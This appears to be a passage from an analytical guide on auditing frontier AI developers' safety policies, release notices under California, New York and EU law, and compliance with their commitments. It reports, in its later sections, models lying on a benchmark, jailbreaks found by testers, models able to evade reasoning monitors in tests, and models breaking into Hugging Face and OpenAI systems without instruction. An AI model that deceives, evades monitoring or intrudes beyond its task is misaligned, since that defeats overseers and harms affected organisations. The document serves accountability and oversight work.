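One reason Anthropic gives for version 3.0 is that its tests for biological risk have become ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer studies take so much time that stronger models arrive before the results do. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company to build alone. It also argues that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals continued.

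Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the change, gives a personal defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Anthropic had always kept the ability to revise the policy. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not keep. They also worry that other developers will copy the loosening but not the new Risk Reports, and note that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less.

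Events can also force a company to revise its policy. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company would be expected to revise its policy after learning that much about a danger.

These arguments support changing a policy, but not doing so quietly. Anthropic could have made all 86 of its changes and listed every one.

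### What the law requires

California and the European Union regulate revisions differently. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The $500 million revenue test for a large developer includes its affiliates' revenue, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

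The European code of practice works faster, but mostly out of public view. Signatories must send the AI Office every update within five business days of confirming it. According to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also record the version, the date and the reasons for the change. Zhu describes this record as a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner after events such as a serious incident.

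Neither regime requires a list of the individual changes. A justification only has to give the company's reasons for revising its policy, so Anthropic could justify version 3.0 by pointing to its competitors without mentioning the list of capabilities it dropped. In a European changelog, a company has to explain how the framework changed, but it could write that it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive" and leave the reader to find a dozen separate changes. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect and 67% after. The sample, with three revisions before and five after, is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it gives no sign of improvement.

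A checker can test compliance with even a bare duty to justify changes. xAI's latest revision is dated 30 June 2026, and Zhu found 44 material changes in it but no published explanation. If xAI is a large developer under the law and the revision was a material modification, a justification was due by 30 July. But the statute does not define "material modification", and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu's definition covers changes to single commitments.

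### Marked-up texts and public logs

The simplest remedy is a redline, a marked-up text that shows every word the developer added or deleted. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. Its policy page links to one for each version from 3.1 to 3.4, and it also published one for version 2.2. There is none for version 3.0, although readers needed one most for that version.

To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced the small revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision had 61 commitments and five material changes, and the redline showed all five. Anthropic's written summaries omitted one of the changes and only partly disclosed another. Zhu classed four of the five as weakenings. Anthropic had described the two main updates as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

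A redline marks a changed threshold and a moved comma in the same way. Of the 15 passages marked in the redline for version 3.1, six were editorial. For two of the material changes, nothing Anthropic published showed whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, might mark nearly every line. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement, though a redline together with such a list would save readers the most work.

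Until developers do this, outsiders have to keep the record. The Midas Project logs policy edits in its AI Policy Watchtower. The group has also accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The log is useful for learning that a policy has changed, but it doesn't measure how open a company is. Suppose it recorded ten unannounced changes at one company and four at another. The first company could still be more open, if it had announced 90 of its 100 material changes and the second had announced only one of its five.

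Zhu used outside trackers only as leads and confirmed every version on the developer's pages or in the Internet Archive. A checker who learns of an edit from the Watchtower should confirm it the same way, then record in the list of commitments the date from which each changed line applies.

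## Checking that each new model was properly notified

To apply the right version of a policy, a checker also has to know what the developer released and when. Developers announce most new models prominently, but they also add models to a menu, open them to a few partners, or replace one version with another under the same name. Any of these may require a release notice. The checker has to find the releases independently, then find the notices and count the days between each release and its notice.

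### Notices the public can read

California's rule is the easiest to check. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing model.

Every report must contain seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that includes all eleven items satisfies the law.

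The first seven items are mostly routine details. The last four connect the release to the developer's framework, so omissions there matter more. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model once it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Most arguments about late notices are likely to be about whether that exclusion applies.

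New York has adopted almost the same rule as California, though it is not yet in force. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, so the act covers no release made in 2026. The amending bill on the Senate's website has the same eleven items for the transparency report, deadline and definition of "deploy" as California's rule, so one system card can serve both states.

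New York also requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It need not list individual releases, so it would not help a checker confirm that a particular model had the required notice.

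### Notices only regulators see

In the European Union, the first notice can come long before a release. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of knowing that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Developers submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform the Commission runs to keep such documents confidential. In the notification, they may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

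The second notice is the Model Report. Developers that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) must send it to the AI Office by the time they place the model on the EU market. It is much more detailed than a Californian report and must include all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the limits of the developer's safeguards, and a high-level account of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months.

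A developer that supplies an interim report without delay may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. As with frameworks, the public receives at most a summary, and a developer need not publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code sets no deadline for the summary.

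An invented timetable shows how little of this an outsider sees. A developer learns on 1 June 2026 that a model in training will pass the threshold, and it plans to launch on 5 October:

- 15 June: last day to notify the Commission
- 13 July: last day to finalise its framework, if it notified on 15 June (the code allows four weeks from notification, and also requires the framework to be ready two weeks before launch)
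- 5 October: Model Report due at launch
- 26 October: Model Report due if the AI Office accepts an interim report

The public sees the launch on 5 October and perhaps a summary later. If the developer notified the Commission in August, two months late, the public would see no difference.

This gap could eventually narrow, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protections for trade secrets. A model's presence on the list would show that the Commission knows about it, but not that the developer gave notice on time, because the Commission can also designate models it discovers itself. A model's absence would be even weaker evidence about notification, since the Commission might have accepted the developer's argument that the model poses no systemic risk.

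| Notice | Who owes it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Before or at deployment | The public |
| New York transparency report, from 2027 | The same group, for models with a link to New York | Before or at deployment | The public |
| New York disclosure statement, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | The state office |
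| EU notification | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after reaching the threshold, or learning that the model will | The Commission |
| EU Model Report | Signatories of the code | At launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The AI Office |
| EU public summary | Signatories, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk | None stated | The public |

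California also receives confidential notices. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

### Building a log of releases

The checker should list the releases first and then look for a notice for each one. Starting from the system cards would be easier, because developers collect them on one page, but the resulting log would miss every model released without a card.

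Most entries in the list of models come from the developer's announcements. The developer's technical documentation usually lists the models that programmers can call, often with dated identifiers. Cloud companies that resell access keep their own catalogues, and consumer apps show new models in menus and release notes. For each model, the checker records the earliest date in each source, who could use the model on that date, and the developer's exact words for the release, such as "preview" or "experimental". The checker also saves a copy of each page, as they would for a policy.

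The delay is then a subtraction:

delay in days = date the report appeared − date of first deployment

Subtracting the model's release date from the report's date gives the delay, which is positive if the report came late and negative if it came early. Often the checker knows only that something changed between two visits. Suppose a model was missing from a catalogue on 1 March and present on 3 March, while its report was missing on 10 March and present on 12 March. The delay is at least 7 days (3 to 10 March) and at most 11 (1 to 12 March), so the checker should log "7 to 11 days". Same-day cases also need the hour, because a report posted in the evening does not accompany a model that went on sale that morning, even though the subtraction gives zero.

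The next step is to compare the report with the eleven items and mark each as present, missing, or withheld with a reason. If the report doesn't mention outside evaluators, that counts as a gap even if none took part, because the developer must summarise how far they were involved, including when they weren't involved at all. If some items arrive later, the log needs two delays, one for the first notice and one for the complete notice. For example, if a report appears on launch day with eight items and the other three are added on day 20, the delays are 0 days and 20 days.

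The checker must also decide which document to examine. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its "Safety and Security Model Report" is what California calls a transparency report, and that the company also publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch. California requires publication on a website, so a Model Report sent only to the EU's AI Office would not comply. The checker should therefore look for the eleven items in what OpenAI has published, whatever the document is called.

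Edits made after a report is published are easy to miss. The European code requires a changelog for each updated Model Report, but the changelog goes to the AI Office. SB 53 doesn't mention changelogs for transparency reports. Saving and hashing the report on launch day, after a week and after a month would catch most early edits. These edits are often innocent, and may even fix a mistake that a reader pointed out, but they still matter for the log because they can make an incomplete notice look as though it had been complete from the start.

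If no report can be found, the entry should read "no notice found" rather than "breach", because outsiders often cannot measure whether a model has crossed California's computing threshold, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

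### Four models in the log

The table applies the method to four models, two of them released before California's law took effect. The dates come from the developers' announcements and reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 have two rows each because the answer depends on which release the timing is measured from.

| Release | Start of the clock | Report dated | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental release | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
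| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general availability | 17 June 2025 | 16 April 2025 | −62 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | Not scored | Not scored |
| GPT-5.6, general release | July 2026 | Not scored | Not scored |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the simple case because OpenAI published its system card on launch day. The publication date establishes when OpenAI gave notice, but not whether the card's contents met the company's framework.

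The GPT-5.6 rows have a start date but no score. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI dates the preview to 26 June and promises general availability within weeks. A checker should enter a delay only after saving a dated report and confirming that it covers the version being checked. OpenAI says it publishes details at launch, which is a reason to expect a report but doesn't establish its date. The announcement covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and each needs its own row. One report could cover all three, or the smaller models might fall below California's threshold.

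Grok 4 had the longest gap, at 42 days, but this broke no legal deadline because neither California's reporting duty nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied when it launched. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

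Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 and to free users within a week. It did not publish a model card at first. Critics pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new public releases, and had also promised transparency in Seoul.

That April, Google told TechCrunch in reply that an experimental release is a limited one, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. The company said it had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card on 16 April, well before general availability. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

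Both sides could be right about the dates, since the card came 22 days after the public could first use the model and 62 days before general availability. Neither pledge gave a deadline in days, so the 22-day gap shown in the log does not establish a breach. Still, Google's reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a safety report, because calling the model experimental did not reduce whatever risks people faced when they used it in its first three weeks.

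The same sequence would be harder to defend under SB 53, which makes no exception for experimental models. Google would have to argue that it gave the public access primarily to evaluate the model. That argument has some basis, since gathering feedback is a kind of evaluation, but it gets weaker as more people use the model for ordinary tasks like writing emails or fixing code. A company that charges for access would also struggle to call evaluation the main purpose.

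### Previews that never end

Previews are a general problem because a developer can keep a model in one for months. If the model's report is due only at general availability, the developer can delay it for as long as the preview lasts. If a newer model replaces the preview first, the report never becomes due on the developer's reading, so nobody would see it as late.

A checker can test the label against how people use the model. Prices, terms that allow commercial use, a place in an app's default menu and the lack of a waiting list suggest a release for use. A short trial with named testers, who must report what they find, suggests evaluation. The checker should record the delay under both readings in the log, with the evidence for each, so that readers who disagree with the checker's choice can still use the entry.

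The label matters even less in Europe. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company places a model on the market when it first makes it available there, whether through an app, a download, a cloud service or a programming interface. Using a model only inside the company can also count, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The guidelines behind the FAQ are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

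### Releases to selected partners

GPT-5.6 raises a different problem because its preview was closed to the public. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown the models to the US government beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners".

California's definition has no minimum number of users. Even one company that uses the model in its own work counts as a third party, and giving it access triggers the reporting deadline. Access only for testing does not, however many companies have it. The due date for GPT-5.6 therefore depends on the main purpose of the partners' access. The report was due by 26 June if they had the models mainly for ordinary use, or by the general release in July if they had them mainly for evaluation. The government's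 request explains why the group was small, but not which purpose was the main one.

OpenAI announced its preview, but a developer that didn't could give partners a model on 1 June, launch it publicly with a report on 22 June, and appear to have reported without delay. If the partners had been using the model in their products, the true delay would be 21 days.

Partners tend to reveal early access publicly, however. A customer may say in a launch-day testimonial that its engineers have relied on the model for weeks, or a cloud catalogue may list the model as available on request. Neither proves a breach, because the customer might have been testing, but the checker can ask the customer when it got access and whether it used the results in real work. The partner's location also matters, because access given only to companies outside the EU would not normally trigger the EU notification deadline,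 though it could trigger California's.

### When an update becomes a new model

Developers change models constantly, and a new report for every small fix would be excessive. California requires one for a "substantially modified" version, but does not define the phrase. Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report.

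The nearest passage in OpenAI's framework applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. For these, the company will update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also says that releasing an updated model may trigger lighter tests. A checker could reasonably ask OpenAI whether it uses the same test for California. Google DeepMind's rule for reassessing later versions also depends on the company's own judgement.

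The EU's one numerical test applies only to businesses that modify somebody else's model. Such a business becomes the model's provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. There is no numerical threshold for the original developer. Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes its model in a way that requires an updated Model Report must finish updating the report before putting the changed version on the market.

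A vague test lets a developer divide one large change into several small ones. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 10 points on a hacking test as substantial, then releases five updates, each three points better than the one before. No single update gains 10 points, but the fifth version is 15 points above the one in the last report. Comparing each version with the last *reported* version would prevent this. The fourth update would then trigger a notice, because it is 12 points above the reported version.

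Updates are harder to find when the developer keeps the same public name. Release notes and dated identifiers in the technical documentation help. The checker can also send the model a fixed set of questions every week and watch for a sudden shift in the answers. A shift might come from a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or safety filter rather than a new model, so it is a reason to log the date and ask the developer what changed.

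## Comparing the policy with what the developer did

The checker can use the list of commitments and the log of releases to compare what the policy required for a given model with what the developer's documents show. The Midas Project did this for several OpenAI models in 2026 and accused the company of breaking its own rules. OpenAI denied each accusation. Both sides rely mostly on documents that anyone can read, so an outsider can test their claims.

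### The steps for one release

1. Fix the version of the policy in force on the day of the release. If the developer has more than one policy, note which one each promise comes from.
2. Find the thresholds that the developer says the model reached.
3. List every safeguard that follows from those thresholds, with its conditions.
4. Look for each safeguard in the system card, and copy out the passage that describes it.
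5. Ask the developer about each gap, and record the answer or the lack of one.
6. Grade each line separately.

The fifth step is worth taking even when the gap looks obvious, because the developer's answer can change the finding. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several disputes, reports that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new assessment after a material gain in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests therefore covered it. When asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations.

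A checker would suspect after the first answer that Google had skipped the assessment, but after the second would ask whether Google had done one without publishing it.

A safeguard that the developer plainly applied needs no grade. For the gaps, four grades are enough:

| Grade | When it applies | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach shown | The duty applied and the developer did not do what it required. Both facts come from the developer or from a test that others can repeat. | An exception in the policy that the checker missed |
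| Breach likely | The evidence points to a breach, but one of those facts is an inference. | Direct evidence of that fact |
| Wording disputed | The text can bear two readings, and they give different results. | An earlier record of how the developer applied the clause |
| Evidence missing | The duty is clear, but outsiders cannot see whether the developer met it. | The developer's internal record |

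xAI came close to the top grade in 2025. In August it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If the framework had no exception for coding models, the grade is "breach shown", because the checker needs only a number in the policy and a test score. Gallagher also argues that coding agents pose a greater risk of escaping control than chatbots do. That may be right, but it concerns whether xAI's exception was wise, and it has no bearing on the grade.

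### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The policy in force was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so for any launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests. Although the rating was precautionary, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so the checker can treat the threshold as reached.

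The framework lists four requirements at that level:

| Requirement | What OpenAI reported in the system card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic, and monitoring | Found, in outline |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor of conversations, action against accounts, and identity checks for some users | Found |
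| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring of internal use after the fact | Gap |
| Contributions to cyberdefence policy and tools | An access programme for people defending computer systems | Found |

Even the entries marked "found" need care. In the passage on security, OpenAI refers to protecting the weights that power ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. It probably reused the text, so the checker should ask whether the new model has the same protections.

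The misuse safeguards existed, but that doesn't show they were good enough. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden requests, against one part of the defences. They found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it expected to catch users who got through. A checker can record that judgement but cannot easily call it a breach, because "sufficiently" is such a loose standard.

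The dispute concerns misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The disputed clause requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI deploys such a model internally on a large scale, and it cites an appendix that describes them. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that they apply only when a model has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without a person directing it. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

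### Testing both readings

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column next to the disputed clause, where OpenAI describes the risk. The company was concerned that an autonomous model able to get past its sandbox or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. OpenAI also calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and says it selects them by first working out how the risk could plausibly arise. On this reading, a model that lacks autonomy cannot pose this risk and so does not need the safeguards.

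However, OpenAI made the safeguard conditional on large-scale internal deployment, not on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report on any model rated High or Critical in any category it tracks, without requiring that the model be autonomous. This commitment is softer, because it appears in a column headed "Potential response", but it also suggests that the safeguard does not depend on autonomy.

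The appendix cited in the clause is worse for OpenAI. It lists five claims a developer can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That claim would have little use if the requirement covered only autonomous models. The more natural reading is that the requirement applies to every model rated High for cyber, and that OpenAI can meet it by showing that a model lacks autonomous capability.

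Readers with no stake in this launch mostly interpreted the framework the same way. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it added "probably". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

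A checker should also test each reading against the facts, because winning the argument about wording might not settle whether OpenAI complied.

OpenAI interpreted its policy to mean that it complied if the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't prove autonomy, because experts were using the model to look for software bugs rather than leaving it to run an attack alone. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

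OpenAI also treated uncertainty in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule out the ability, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. Had it applied the cautious rule to autonomy too, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. The framework does not require equal caution about both, so the grade on this reading is "evidence missing".

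On the Midas Project's reading, the grade is "breach likely". OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring checks activity only afterwards, so it does not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI sets out its protections and how well they work. That admission is strong evidence of a gap, but the grade also depends on two inferences. The first is that internal use was "large-scale". OpenAI does not define the term or say how many staff used the model, but it monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that use was wide. The second is that OpenAI did not rely on other grounds that the framework allows, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions.

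The grade is "wording disputed", with the text favouring the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's launch-day note doesn't change the text that was in force. A company can explain what it meant, but the checker grades the policy as published. OpenAI could have amended the clause before launching the model.

Two internal records would probably settle the case. The first is any document from before February 2026 that shows how OpenAI had been applying the clause, such as staff guidance. If it already mentioned autonomy, OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable. The second is the decision on this model by the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that oversees the framework. This record should exist, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject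 to some limits.

The same question can arise with every later model that OpenAI rates High for cyber. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the next model to get safeguards for that level, and its system card also has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had met this requirement.

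### OpenAI's two frameworks

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved one OpenAI policy. Since 28 May 2026 there have been two, because OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents differ in ways that matter to a checker:

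| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
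| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| What OpenAI promises to publish at launch | The scope of testing, evaluations in each category, the reasons for deploying and, above the High threshold, the safeguards | "Details" of its assessments |

OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under California's law and says that the two documents together describe its practices. A checker therefore can't assume that a promise in one document also appears in the other, or that OpenAI complies with both if it complies with one.

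Anthropic's separate compliance document raises the same problem. Gallagher criticises it for defining risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If that is right, Anthropic could follow its legal framework while breaking a stronger commitment in its voluntary one.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the new framework commits OpenAI to assigning each model a risk tier in each of four categories and applying different safeguards at each tier. OpenAI's system cards for these models contain no tiers. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

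Forlini's summary describes firmer commitments than the framework contains. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it some discretion. It defines tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for it, so there was none to assign. OpenAI promises measures suited to the model and its deployment, "as appropriate", but doesn't list the safeguards that follow from each tier.

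OpenAI seems to commit to assigning tiers internally. Before deployment, it runs tests designed to indicate whether a model has reached a new tier, and it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. That review would be difficult without some view of which tier the model was in.

OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. It records its assessment results in its Model Report and says that it also publishes "details" of them at launch. Readers might expect those details to include the tier, which is the most basic result, but a company could describe its tests at length without giving it.

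For two of the categories, an outsider can work out the likely tier anyway. The definition of Tier 2 for cyber offence repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical. The same is true of biological and chemical threats. This allows a rough translation of the ratings that OpenAI did publish for GPT-5.6:

| Category | Rating in the GPT-5.6 system card | Likely tier |
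|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High | 2 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High, for biological and chemical risk | 2, for those risks |
| Harmful manipulation | No equivalent category | None defined |
| Loss of control | Below High in AI self-improvement, which covers only part of this risk | Cannot be inferred |

The ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and match those in the card for the June preview. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a Critical rating for cybersecurity, which would correspond to Tier 3. Forlini also reports that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories, which may be true of the headings but understates what OpenAI disclosed about cyber and biological risk.

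The Midas Project's complaint is much stronger for loss of control. As it points out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so OpenAI's published ratings cannot substitute for the missing tier. The Astra system card also contains findings directly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI wrote there that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Those conditions were mostly tests in which OpenAI had told the model to try to evade the monitors.

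Tier 2 includes the ability to evade such monitoring, but it also requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of tests and to match a human expert on long, complex tasks. A model that behaves deceptively only in narrow tests, after heavy prompting, would be in Tier 1. An outsider could argue for placing Astra in either tier, or even in Tier 3 if it could outperform the best human experts on most complex projects. Only OpenAI knows whether it chose a tier, and which one.

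The three promises involved deserve different findings:

- On assigning tiers internally, the grade is "evidence missing".
- On publishing tier numbers, there is no breach to grade, because OpenAI did not expressly promise it.
- On publishing details about loss of control, the grade is "wording disputed", since OpenAI published relevant findings but no overall result.

The Model Report for each release would settle most of this if OpenAI had dated its loss-of-control assessment before the launch. The Model Report is also OpenAI's transparency report for California, so a checker can reasonably ask for a link to it. If OpenAI answers that the system card is the published version, the checker can ask whether it sent a fuller one to the EU's AI Office. Officials there could look up the tier without any new access to the company.

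The argument about tiers has drawn attention away from OpenAI's firmer promise that, when a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. On 18 August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had added monitoring to Astra, with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September. To test the promise, a checker needs to know when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, when it specified the new standards, and whether it kept developing the model in between. The grade is "evidence missing" until these facts are established.

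### How much a developer's silence counts

Silence in a system card counts more heavily against a developer that had promised to publish the missing information.

Suppose a checker starts out 70% confident that a developer carried out a required assessment. If it did not, the system card will almost certainly lack one, say in 95% of cases. If it did, and had promised to publish the result, the result will be missing in only 10% of cases. (All these figures are invented.) Finding nothing then lowers the checker's confidence sharply:

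0.70 × 0.10 / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 20%

Now suppose that the developer made no promise to publish, and that companies in this position leave out 60% of the assessments they carry out. The same silence has a much smaller effect:

0.70 × 0.60 / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 60%

GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to the first calculation. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish information about the safeguards for any model above the High threshold, although it may redact or summarise. If it had put full misalignment safeguards in place, it would have had both a duty and a strong incentive to describe them. The missing tier numbers are closer to the second calculation, because OpenAI might have assigned them in a Model Report and used the more familiar High and Critical ratings in public.

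In both examples, there is still a meaningful chance that the developer took the step its policy describes but published no record of it. A checker who reports "no published evidence that OpenAI assigned a tier" will still be right if the company later produces the record, but one who reports "OpenAI did not assign a tier" may have to retract it.

### When developers report their own lapses

Sometimes outsiders learn that a developer departed from its policy only because the developer discloses it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The deadline was public, but the completion date was not, so no outside reader could have found the delay.

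OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.3-Codex had a larger effect. The company said that its monitoring of internal Codex use was after the fact and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report. If it had said only that it monitored all internal use, a checker would probably have marked the safeguard as present, because it roughly matched the requirement, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case.

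Self-reports can also reveal parts of an incident that outsiders did not see. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI added that the models were undergoing an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and that they had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

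That report shows that a control failed, but not that OpenAI broke a commitment, because a company can install every safeguard it promised and still suffer a break-in. To find out whether OpenAI broke one, the checker would have to list the controls the framework called for during the test and determine whether each was in place that day.

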